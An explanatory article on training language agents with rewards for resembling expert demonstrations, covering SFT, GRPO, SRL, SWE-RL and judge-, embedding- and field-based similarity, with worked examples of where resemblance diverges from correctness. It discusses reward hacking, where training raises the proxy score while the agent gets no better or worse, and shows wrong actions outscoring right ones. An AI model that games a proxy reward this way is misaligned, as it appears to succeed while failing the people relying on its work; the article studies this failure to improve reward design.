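# Rewards for resembling an expert in training language agents, and where they diverge from correctness

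## What is a reward from expert demonstrations, and why use one?

A reward from expert demonstrations is a training score that rises as a language model's output gets closer to what an expert produced in the same situation. The expert may be a person, though in much recent work it is a stronger model. Researchers use these rewards when they have good worked solutions but no easy way to check new ones, or when the model they are training almost never solves the task by itself. The score is a stand-in for the actual goal. For example, someone who trains an agent to repair software wants the bug fixed, whether or not the patch looks like an engineer's.

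### Policies, actions and demonstrations

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a string gives the probability of the whole string. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a probability distribution over actions given the situation, or state. A language agent is a language model used as a policy to act on something, such as a browser, a terminal or a set of software tools. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the state as whatever the agent has access to at that moment, such as the contents of a web page, the output of a tool or a description of the surroundings in words.

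The researcher decides what counts as one action. For a web agent it may be a click on a button, and for an assistant a tool call with its arguments. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reasoning. An action there is one step of the written solution in maths problems, such as a line of algebra, and a shell command in coding tasks. A rollout is one sampled attempt by the policy at either a single step or a whole task.

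An expert demonstration is a recorded solution that an agent learns from. *ZeroHero* (2026), a method for training very small agents, uses a typical procedure. It runs a larger model, the expert, on the tasks, keeps the episodes that succeed, and splits each one into pairs of the history at a decision and the expert's response. In *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026), the history includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the available tools and all earlier observations. The response in each pair is the demonstrated action, the one action the expert took in that state. Each demonstration can yield many pairs. Deng and colleagues got 134,000 single-step examples from 5,000 coding demonstrations in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had arrived at a correct patch.

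A record of expert demonstrations contains only one action per state. It doesn't show the alternatives or how they would have turned out.

### Copying the expert token by token

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to give high probability to the expert's exact tokens. For a prompt $x$ and an expert response $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises

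$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the expert's tokens before position $t$. Every token enters the sum on the same terms, a filler word as much as the digit on which the answer depends. As Chen and Yuille point out, the same decision can have several valid textual forms (one tool call, two formats), and they also object that SFT never compares the expert's action with the wrong one the model would have chosen in its place.

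Another weakness of SFT is that the model always continues from the expert's prefix during training, but has to continue from its own in use. A mistake takes it into a state that no demonstration covers, where another mistake is more likely, so errors compound. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, usually called exposure bias, among the limits of plain SFT, together with overfitting and weak generalisation.

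Overfitting can be severe. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 1,000 hard maths problems with long, correct solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The model's average score on four competition-level benchmarks fell by about a third, from 24.6% to 16.6% after SFT on the full reasoning and to 16.3% after SFT on the final write-ups alone.

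How well SFT generalises can depend on the model's size and the training schedule. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained four sizes of one model family on the same 20,480 long maths solutions, after discarding any with a wrong answer. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 14.7% to 66.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a test of graduate-level science, which the training data did not cover. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, gained little or got worse on every benchmark and kept producing long-winded answers. Transfer to other subjects was poor after one pass through the data but recovered after eight. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when the researchers combined sixteen passes with a constant high learning rate.

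Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another reason for SFT's poor reputation. When the two methods are compared on the same problems, reinforcement learning typically uses eight rollouts per problem and SFT uses one. When the researchers gave SFT the same total, about 138,000 rollouts, it generalised as well as reinforcement learning, and somewhat better with a good mixture of sources. However, the best mixture took nine tenths of its data from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and someone whose model cannot solve the problems has no such data. So the case against SFT is strongest when the model is small and the demonstrations are few and long, as in Deng and colleagues' setting.

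### Rewarding only the result

The other standard way is to let the model make its own attempts and give each one an outcome reward, which is based on its checked result. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right or the patch passes its tests, and 0 if not. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward doesn't depend on the expert's wording, so the model can solve the task in a way that no demonstration shows.

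Most of the work discussed here uses an algorithm named GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes for each one an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

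Take a group of eight, the size Deng and colleagues use. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Now let all eight fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which leaves 0 on top of the fraction for every rollout. The standard deviation is 0 as well, and implementations therefore add a small constant to the denominator, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) spells out. Each advantage comes to exactly 0. The group gives the algorithm no reason to prefer any attempt to any other, and all the computation that went into it is lost. (Eight successes have the same effect, but there the model has less left to learn.)

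How often this happens depends on the model's success rate $p$ on the problem. If attempts are independent, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 17% of groups at $p = 0.2$ and 92% at $p = 0.01$. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the comfortable range between 0.2 and 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups should contain both a success and a failure. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region below this range the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the hard problems in that work, even with sixteen attempts at each, and no number of attempts will help when the success rate is zero. Deng and colleagues saw this effect on their thousand problems, where outcome rewards left the 7-billion-parameter model at 24.5%, practically where it began.

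*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems on which every rollout fails and the model's relative performance. Some negative correlation is expected regardless of the training signal, because a weaker model fails more problems.

Some remedies need no expert. A common one is to discard uniform groups and sample others until the batch is full. Every group then carries a signal, but the extra sampling takes more computation, and the model still learns nothing from the hardest problems. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several more, including a method that builds advantages from the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. However, entropy reflects how unsure the model was, not how close an attempt came to a solution.

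In some settings, checking whether the agent succeeded is difficult or slow. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that seems to go through, with no sign of whether the agent filled in each field correctly. Software engineering tasks usually have tests, but running them on a large codebase for every rollout is slow.

### Scoring resemblance

A similarity reward combines elements of both methods. The model produces its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and is scored on how closely that attempt resembles an expert demonstration. This score is a proxy reward, meaning a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the real goal.

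Suppose four of the eight failed attempts score 0.6 for resemblance and the other four score 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The problem contributed nothing before, but it now moves the model towards the attempts that look more like the expert's, even though all eight are still wrong. Deng and colleagues designed their method for this situation.

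Dividing by the spread also removes the scale, so scores of 0.41 and 0.39 would again have given advantages of +1 and −1. A tiny difference in resemblance can therefore affect the model's training as much as a large one. This means a similarity measure has to rank the few attempts within each group correctly, which it may not do even if it tracks quality on average over thousands of outputs.

Researchers have built similarity rewards in four main ways. Text overlap measures how much wording an output shares with the demonstration, as Deng and colleagues do for solution steps and SWE-RL, a 2025 system, does for code patches. Action-field matching compares the parts of each action separately, as *STAR* (2026) does with the arguments of a function call. Other rewards are based on the probabilities a model assigns. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes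 a code-completion system that is rewarded for retrieving material that makes the reference code easier for a language model to predict. A learned critic is a separate model trained to supply the score, for example by predicting how similar a half-written piece of code will be to the reference once finished.

These categories overlap. *ActionOPD* (2026) is a case of field matching because it compares actions by content and ignores the reasoning before them. But it compares each action with three responses sampled from a teacher model, so the share of matches estimates the probability that the teacher would have taken the same action.

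### Resembling the expert and being right

An action is correct if it validly advances the task, and an answer or patch is correct if it solves the problem, regardless of what the expert did.

A solution can have sound steps but a wrong final answer if it goes wrong only in its last line, and a bad argument can reach the right answer by luck. Hou and colleagues found that SFT improved further when they added about 98,000 rollouts with wrong final answers to the training set, and they suggest that many of the steps in those rollouts were sound. An outcome reward also reflects only what its check covers, so a program can pass every test and still contain a security flaw. Even so, Masud and colleagues regard running the code as the most faithful reward wherever it is possible. They would use similarity only as a supplement for such tasks, and as the main reward where nothing can run, as with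 a program fragment or a prose description.

If a demonstrated action was correct, an exact copy of it in the same state is correct too. But a model in training rarely produces exact copies, and the resemblance score alone can't show whether any other action is correct. *RMSWeb* (2026), on training web agents, gives the example of an agent that chooses what to click by number. The actions "click 18" and "click 19" differ by a single character but can hit different elements of the page. The amounts 100 and 1000 also look nearly alike. Conversely, an action in quite different words may do just what the expert's did. When a higher score doesn't mean a better action, training can keep raising the score while the agent gets no better at the task, or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Whether a similarity reward is safe to train on therefore depends on when a higher score means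 a better action, which can't be determined from the reward's formula.

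## How is text similarity turned into a reward, and what did training on it achieve?

Two systems from 2025 set the pattern for rewards based on text overlap. In February, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained one of Meta's Llama models to repair software, scoring each attempt by its overlap with the human developers' repair. In October, Deng and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), which applies the same kind of score to single steps of maths solutions and coding sessions. Both groups measured overlap with SequenceMatcher, a tool that comes with the programming language Python.

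### How SequenceMatcher scores two texts

The documentation of Python's *difflib*, the module that contains SequenceMatcher, describes a simple recursive procedure. It finds the longest unbroken run of elements that the two sequences share. It then repeats the search on whatever lies to the left of that run, and on whatever lies to the right, until it finds nothing more. If the matched runs contain $M$ elements in total and the two sequences together have $T$ elements, the score is

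$$R = \frac{2M}{T}.$$

The 2 is there because each matched element appears once in each sequence. Identical sequences score 1, and sequences with nothing in common score 0. By the documentation's rule of thumb, a score above 0.6 is a close match.

Suppose the expert's next line is `3x+6=12` and the model writes `3x=12-6`. Each line has seven characters, so $T = 14$. The longest run they share is `=12`, which has three characters. To the left of it, the model has `3x` and the expert has `3x+6`, so `3x` adds two more matching characters. To the right, the model has `-6` and the expert has nothing. So $M = 5$ and $R = 10/14$, or about 0.71. The 6 appears in both lines but on opposite sides of `=12`, so it doesn't count as a match. The two lines are algebraically equivalent, but the model's reward is about 0.29 below the maximum because it arranged the equation differently.

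The score can also depend on which text comes first. "Tide" and "diet" share no run longer than one letter, and SequenceMatcher breaks ties by choosing the run that starts earliest in the first sequence. With "tide" first, it matches the t, and since nothing follows the t in "diet", the score is 0.25. With "diet" first, it matches the d and then the e, so the score is 0.5.

The programmer chooses what counts as an element. SequenceMatcher accepts lists of words or lines, but it compares ordinary strings character by character. The code that Meta released for SWE-RL passes file contents and patches as strings, so it compares individual characters. Deng and colleagues refer only to "elements" in their formula, but a solution step passed in as plain text would also be compared character by character.

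SequenceMatcher's default settings can make it miss matches in long texts. Once the second sequence has at least 200 elements, it marks every element that makes up more than 1% of that sequence as junk. It can then match a junk element only by extending a neighbouring match. This saves time and works well for files compared line by line, where the most common element is probably a blank line. But when ordinary text is compared by character, almost all of it consists of common elements. In one string that a user reported on Python's bug tracker, the heuristic had marked the space and nineteen letters as junk. A stretch of text without any rarer character can then go unmatched even if it is identical in both texts. Python's newer documentation warns of "pathological cases" and advises users to consider turning the heuristic (the `autojunk` argument) off.

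How much this harms a reward depends on the order of the arguments. If the expert's text comes second, every rollout in a group is scored with the same list of junk characters, but if the model's text comes second, the heuristic applies to a rollout of 210 characters and not to one of 190, so GRPO would be comparing scores calculated in different ways. Deng and colleagues put the expert's action second in their formula but don't mention the setting. The heuristic would rarely affect shell commands, since the one they print as an example is about 65 characters long, but a written-out maths step or a code patch can easily exceed 200.

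### Training on one step at a time

SRL needs expert solutions in numbered steps, each with a title and the working underneath. For maths, Deng and colleagues used the thousand problems with DeepSeek R1 solutions on which SFT had done badly. According to their appendix, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the solutions into this format under instructions to follow the original reasoning, so the wording the policy has to match may be partly Gemini's. The researchers discarded any solutions that failed a format check.

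A solution with $N$ steps yields $N-1$ training prompts. Prompt $k$ contains the problem and the expert's first $k-1$ steps, and the target is step $k$. For a five-step solution, the first prompt contains only the problem, and the fourth contains the problem and three steps. The fifth step is never a target under this definition, so the reward usually doesn't cover the line that states the answer. SRL shares SFT's exposure bias because the earlier steps in each prompt are the expert's.

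According to a footnote, the model did better when the prompt also included the title of the next step, such as "Coprime Pairs". These titles aren't provided at test time, and they are a considerable hint because deciding what to try next is often the hard part of a competition problem.

The policy responds to a prompt by writing a private monologue, which can be informal and of any length, and then the single next step. The reward is the overlap between that step and the expert's. The monologue isn't scored, so the policy can reason in its own way, but the reward doesn't measure whether that reasoning is sound. A reply that breaks the required format gets a reward of −1.

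The penalty has a large effect on the advantages. If four of eight rollouts score 0.6 and the other four score 0.4, their advantages are +1 and −1. If one of the weaker four instead breaks the format and gets a reward of −1, the mean falls to 0.325 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.51. The malformed reply then gets an advantage of −2.60, the 0.6s get +0.54, and the remaining 0.4s get +0.15. Training now pushes those 0.4 replies up slightly instead of down, because they are well formed. While a model still makes many format errors, the reward mostly teaches it the format. Resemblance to the expert matters more once those errors become rare.

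Deng and colleagues also drop any prompt whose eight rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, and keep sampling until the batch is full. Training methods like this usually discard groups whose rewards are all the same. The threshold adapts that practice to similarity scores and keeps the smallest differences in overlap from affecting training. But larger differences still affect it, whether they come from the mathematics or the phrasing.

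### What it achieved in maths

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways on the same thousand problems and tested the resulting models on four benchmarks: AMC23, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and Minerva Math. Their headline figure averages seven scores, two for each of the three competitions and one for Minerva Math. For each competition, one score is the mean over 32 sampled answers per problem, and the other uses a single answer generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The right-hand column below counts each benchmark once, using the 32-sample score where there is one.

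| Training | Reported average (%) | Each benchmark once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6 | 14.1 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Outcome reward, starting from partial expert solutions | 26.6 | 26.3 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Stepwise similarity without the filter | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| Stepwise similarity (SRL) | 27.6 | 27.1 |
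| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 | 27.6 |

SRL's stepwise similarity reward beats both SFT and the outcome reward on both scores, but its lead over the outcome reward shrinks from 3.1 points with a single answer to about 1 point across 32 samples. Much of the 3.1-point lead comes from four extra correct answers, two on the 2024 AIME, one on the 2025 AIME and one on AMC23. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to a single-answer score. Across 32 samples, the two methods were about level on AMC23 (51.5% for SRL against 52.0%) and the 2025 AIME (7.1% against 7.4%), and SRL led on the 2024 AIME (13.2% against 11.1%). It also led on Minerva Math, by 36.4% to 33.8%, or about seven of 272 problems.

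The published figures for SRL are also inconsistent, since its seven printed scores average 26.9%, not the stated 27.6%. The stated average would be right if the single-answer score on AMC23 were 55.0%, not the printed 50.0%, so either that score or the average is probably a typo. At 26.9%, SRL would be barely ahead of the method in the fourth row of the table, which scored 26.6%.

That method, called R³, uses the demonstrations without any similarity score. The model starts near the end of an expert solution, with only a step or two missing, and is rewarded for a correct final answer. Training then moves the starting point back towards the beginning. Deng and colleagues point out that SRL did better on the AIME, which is true of the 2024 exam (13.2% against 10.0% over 32 samples), but R³ was ahead by a point on AMC23. There is therefore better evidence that expert solutions help on problems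 this hard than that rewarding resemblance is the best way to use them.

The filter seems to account for as much of the gain as any other part of the design. Without it, the model trained on stepwise similarity scored 24.7%, about the same as the untrained model and below the model trained on a single similarity score for the whole solution. This fits the worry about tiny differences in overlap, since a step often has one obvious wording and the eight attempts at it then differ only in trivial details. But Deng and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated training runs for this or any other comparison, and a different random seed could easily change gaps of one or two points.

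The last row of the table is perhaps the most useful result. Outcome rewards didn't change the original model's average, but they raised it slightly after SRL, and that combination scored highest. Outcome rewards after SFT on the final write-ups reached only 17.4%. So the model could keep learning from right answers after SRL, but not after SFT on this data. SRL followed by outcome rewards also raised a smaller 3-billion-parameter model from 16.4% to 19.5%, compared with 17.7% for outcome rewards alone. The gains don't seem to come from longer answers, as the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions were about as long after SRL as before.

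Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on good demonstrations that divide cleanly into steps. The policy must also follow instructions well enough to produce coherent attempts, or the scores carry no information. They leave comparing similarity functions to future work, so their experiments can't show whether another function would have worked better than SequenceMatcher.

### What it achieved in software

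Both systems were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. A model receives the codebase and a description of the issue and writes a patch, which unit tests check. Brand and Denain rate the risk of contamination as high, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their fixes during training. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos led Steel.dev's leaderboard with 93.9%. The 2025 scores are now outdated as measures of ability, but comparisons between models trained from the same starting point can still be informative about the training methods.

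Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with SRL on the 134,000 single-step examples taken from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding sessions. Each prompt showed the two most recent commands with their outputs. The model generated private reasoning and then the next command, and the reward measured how closely that command's text matched Claude's. Training did not require running any code.

When told which files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the issues, compared with 5.8% for the base model and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, which other researchers had trained from the same base with SFT. When the system had to find the files itself, the scores were 8.6%, 3.2% and 4.2%, respectively. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test problems. Out of 500 issues, 14.8% is 74 fixes and 8.4% is 42, a gap of about three standard errors.

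The cause of the gap is less clear. SWE-Gym-7B, as published, can't have learned from the same data as the SRL model, because SWE-Gym came out in December 2024 and the version of Claude that supplied the SRL demonstrations dates from February 2025. Deng and colleagues call the comparison direct and fair because the two models share a base, but some or all of SRL's advantage could come from more demonstrations or a better expert. Fine-tuning the same base model on the same 134,000 steps would help separate the effect of the method from that of the data, but the paper has no such baseline.

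The skill carried over even though the training rewarded individual commands in a terminal session and the test required a complete patch within a fixed procedure. The model therefore can't have succeeded just by reproducing command strings. Part of the improvement might come from better compliance with the patch format, which was very important in SWE-RL.

### Learning from developers' own patches

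Wei and colleagues took their demonstrations from GitHub pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a codebase. From about 11 million pull requests, they selected some 273,000 that changed code to fix a bug described in a linked issue. The prompt contains the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and the demonstration is the change the developers made. The experts here are people, and the record contains only their finished patches, not their reasoning.

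The policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reasons in words and then writes its edits as pairs of passages, one to find in the file and one to replace it with. A reply in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise, the reward is the similarity between the model's change and the developers' change, as scored by SequenceMatcher. The released code, facebookresearch's *SWE-RL* (2025), includes an example in which the developers added type annotations to the first line of a two-line function. The model's reply replaces just that line, and the reward is exactly 1, regardless of the reasoning before the edit. (The code has since been reorganised and, according to a note, may differ from what Meta ran internally.) A typical fix alters only a few lines, so if the reward compared whole files instead of changes, a model could score close to 1 by editing almost nothing.

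In a test with one attempt per issue, Wei and colleagues supplied the files that needed editing, as Deng and colleagues later did. The model trained with the similarity reward fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Their SFT model, trained on general instruction data and on reasoning and edits synthesised from pull requests, fixed 29.6%. This comparison is better controlled than the one with SWE-Gym-7B because one team trained both models from the same base. The difference is 26 issues out of 500, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples, which is suggestive but not decisive.

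The increase from 5.4% of issues fixed before training to 34.8% after is a poor measure of how much the model learned about repair. The untrained model produced a valid edit format only 12.2% of the time, and a reply in the wrong format can't fix anything. About 44% of its valid replies worked. The trained model wrote valid edits about 95% of the time, and about 36% of those worked. This lower rate doesn't show that training made the model worse at fixing bugs, because the untrained model's few valid replies were probably on easier issues.

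Wei and colleagues also trained another copy of the model with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for a patch that matched the developers' exactly, 0 for one that didn't, and −1 for a bad format as before. This model fixed 29.0% of the issues, 23.6 points more than the untrained model. The similarity reward had produced a gain of 29.4 points, which suggests that giving credit for partial resemblance added the remaining 5.8 points.

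The exact-match reward was probably close to a reward for format alone, because exact matches are so rare. SWE-bench (2025), the team that maintains the benchmark, checked how often submitted patches contained the reference patch word for word. This lenient check ignored comments and any files the reference didn't touch. Excluding one faulty upload, the average rate on SWE-bench Verified was 6.7%, and no submission exceeded 13%. Presumably, matches are most common for one-line fixes and most issues have a rate near zero. When a group of well-formed patches contains no match, the exact-match reward gives no signal, but the graded score still separates a patch that edits the right function from one that edits an unrelated part of the file.

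The low match rate also shows how often a good patch differs from the demonstration. A system that fixes 41% of the issues and matches the reference on at most 13% must have fixed at least 28% with different code. The graded reward gives these patches less than the full reward, and how much less depends on their wording. A broken patch that shares more text with the reference can score higher.

Wei and colleagues report that training on resemblance to patches still improved the model on five kinds of task outside software repair, including mathematics and general language understanding, while the SFT model got worse on average. In SRL, too, outcome rewards worked better after training on similarity than after SFT. In both cases, the model trained on similarity had to write its own reasoning before each scored output, and the reward didn't score that reasoning, whereas the SFT models had to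 reproduce the reasoning in their training data token by token.

SWE-RL's best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, isn't comparable with the 34.8% because it comes from a different procedure. The system had to find the relevant files itself, which makes the task harder, but it could also generate 500 candidate patches per issue and submit the most promising one. It chose by running the project's existing tests and new tests that the model had written to reproduce the bug. With 20 candidates instead of 500, it scored 33.6%. It couldn't have chosen by similarity, because a new issue has no reference patch to compare with. Although Wei and colleagues kept test execution out of the training reward, the final system relied on it to choose which patch to submit.

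## When does a wrong step score above a right one?

GRPO compares each attempt only with others in its group, so a similarity reward does harm when it ranks a wrong action above a right one in the same group. Character overlap can easily produce this ranking error, because an action may work or fail depending on a single character.

Suppose a web agent has typed a search query and the expert's next action was `click(18)`, where 18 is the number of the search button. In one rollout, the agent writes `click(19)`, which opens an unrelated page. In another, it writes `press(Enter)`, which in this example leads to the same results page as the expert's click. The wrong action shares `click(1` and the closing bracket with the expert's, or eight of its nine characters, so SequenceMatcher's 2M/T ratio is 16/18, or 0.89. The right action has twelve characters and shares only the two brackets, so its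 ratio is 4/21, or 0.19.

In a group with three rollouts of `click(19)` and one of `press(Enter)`, the mean reward is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.30 (dividing by the number of rollouts). Each wrong click gets an advantage of +0.58 and the right action gets −1.73, so training makes the agent click the wrong element more often.

The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter. If a fraction $p$ of the group takes the wrong, higher-scoring action and the rest take the right one, the gap cancels out and the advantages are

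$$A_{\text{wrong}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{right}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Deng and colleagues' filter drops groups with nearly equal scores but keeps groups whose scores are far apart and in the wrong order. In such a group, the formula gives a wrong action a larger boost the rarer it is. If seven of eight rollouts correctly press Enter and one clicks 19, the wrong click gets +2.65 and each correct Enter press gets −0.38.

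The same thing happens in algebra. Suppose the expert writes `x = 12 - 5 = 7`. The wrong line `x = 12 - 5 = 8` matches it in 13 of 14 characters and scores 0.93. The right line `x = 7` scores only 0.53, even though all five of its characters match, because a text of $m$ characters can't score above $2m/(m+n)$ against a reference of $n$ characters. One wrong digit in an otherwise exact copy lowers the score by only $1/n$, so a 100-character step with that mistake still scores 0.99.

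Overlap ranks attempts correctly when the worse attempt also looks less like the expert's, as when a patch edits an unrelated function. Many early mistakes are probably like this, which would explain why training on overlap helped. Rewarding only exact matches would keep wrong steps from scoring above right ones, since `click(19)` and `press(Enter)` would both get 0. But it would also remove most of the signal, as it did when Wei and colleagues tried it on code patches. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to give partial credit for similar meaning rather than similar text.

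### Asking a model whether two patches mean the same

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained NVIDIA models to repair software without running any code, because running each patch in its own environment had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training problems. They asked a 72-billion-parameter coding model, Kimi-Dev-72B, whether the policy's patch was similar in meaning to the developers' patch. The reward was the probability that this judge gave to "yes". Exact copies got 1, patches that changed nothing got 0, and patches that the system couldn't parse got −1.

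The researchers compared this reward with text overlap on one 14-billion-parameter model. They also tried setting every similarity score below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of SWE-bench issues fixed, averaged over four attempts per issue.

| Reward | Given the right files (%) | Given four retrieved files (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text overlap | 42.6 | 41.2 |
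| Text overlap, zeroed below 0.5 | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Model-judged similarity | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Model-judged similarity, zeroed below 0.5 | 42.9 | 42.1 |

The judge leads plain text overlap by 0.4 points with the right files (about two more fixes on a test of 500 issues) and by 1.1 points with retrieved files (five or six more). The averages cover repeated attempts by one trained model, not repeated training runs, so the lead could be due to chance. The two rewards may also agree on most pairs of patches, in which case the inversions are real but too rare to affect the results much in this setting.

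Setting low scores to zero helped the text-overlap reward slightly but didn't help the judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that overlap scores below 0.5 are unreliable guidance, while the judge's low scores are still informative. They used the judge without zeroing for their final models, and the software stage of training then raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 39.6% to 43.1%.

Zeroing low scores makes poor matches equal, so an attempt at 0.41 no longer outscores one at 0.19, but a wrong action with a high score keeps that score. In the browser example, `click(19)` stays at 0.89, `press(Enter)` falls from 0.19 to 0, and the advantages remain +0.58 and −1.73. Both algebra lines score above 0.5, so their scores are also unchanged.

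A good judge can correct both kinds of error in the algebra example by detecting the wrong digit and accepting the shorter line. But it still compares two texts and doesn't observe what the code does. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) examines a related problem in models that predict, in words, what an agent's environment will look like next. Judges that compared only the content of two descriptions failed because they measured resemblance, not the consequences for the agent's next action. Telling the judge which action the agent would take partly restored the correct ranking.

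### Comparing meanings as vectors

An embedding model compares meanings with less computation. It turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and is trained so that related texts have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

This can work as a reward when many wordings are acceptable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan headlines. They set scores up to a threshold to zero and rescaled the rest. When model judges compared the headlines with those of an SFT model, the reward-trained model's win rate was 16.1% higher, even though its headlines shared fewer word sequences with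 the references. After the translation training, it scored 5.15 points above the SFT model on a Chinese reading test, so it had kept more of its earlier ability. However, the embedding model was multilingual and could give a high score to text that mixed languages, so the researchers had to add a separate reward for keeping to one language.

Agents pose a harder problem because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of an instruction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding, one saying that money "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. With a reward based on that similarity, the contradiction would score higher than the paraphrase. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the usual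 definition of semantic similarity, which depends mainly on whether two texts share a topic.

Embedding similarity is also unreliable for numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The right answer was closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result for any model and number format was 74%, and the average for four-digit whole numbers was exactly at chance. This test is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, because the model must work out that 20 is more than 15.

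*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tests something closer to the comparison that a reward makes. For 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers tracked how they were written more than their size. So 100 and 1000 can look close because they are written similarly, as they can under text overlap. Even an embedding that represented size perfectly wouldn't solve the browser problem, because it would place 18 and 19 close together when the numbers on page elements are only labels.

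Two experiments that compared similarity measures also favoured plain text over embeddings. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores a response by guessing which instruction produced it and comparing the guess with the real instruction. Counting shared words worked better than comparing embeddings, which place "New York City" close to "Los Angeles". *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similarity to discard redundant lines of reasoning, and embeddings did worst of the four measures tested. The paper suggests that embedding models learn to distinguish topics and miss fine logical differences. Neither experiment rewards resemblance to an expert, but both require distinguishing between texts on the same topic, as a similarity reward does.

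Over a whole task, an agent can also earn credit by repeating itself. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares the steps of failed attempts with those of a reference attempt, using a model that reads both steps together. Retries and repeated page layouts produced many high scores without any progress. The method therefore gives credit only for a match further along the reference than every earlier match, so an agent can't keep earning credit by looping. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), which compares embeddings, is stricter and checks each action only against the next unfinished milestone. Both rules stop agents from earning credit through repetition, but a wrong step that resembles the right milestone is still rewarded.

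### Comparing tool calls field by field

A tool call has parts with known roles, so a reward can compare the tool's name, argument names and argument values separately. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) adds up the credit for each part and rescales the total to between −3 and 3. For tool names and for argument names, the credit is the number of names shared by the model's call and the reference call, divided by the number that appear in either. An argument value earns credit only if it matches exactly. Models trained with this reward did 17% better than untrained ones and 15% better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

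Adding the parts together creates another way for a wrong call to score above a right one. Suppose the expert asks a weather tool about `Paris` on `2026-05-01`, and the model sends the same city and date to a tool that lists concerts. Under the published formula, the tool name earns 0 points, the argument names earn 1 and the two values earn 2. The total is 3 out of a possible 4, which rescales to +1.5. Another attempt calls the weather tool but writes the values as `Paris, France` and `1 May 2026`. If the tool accepts both, this call is right, but it earns only 2 points, which rescales to 0.

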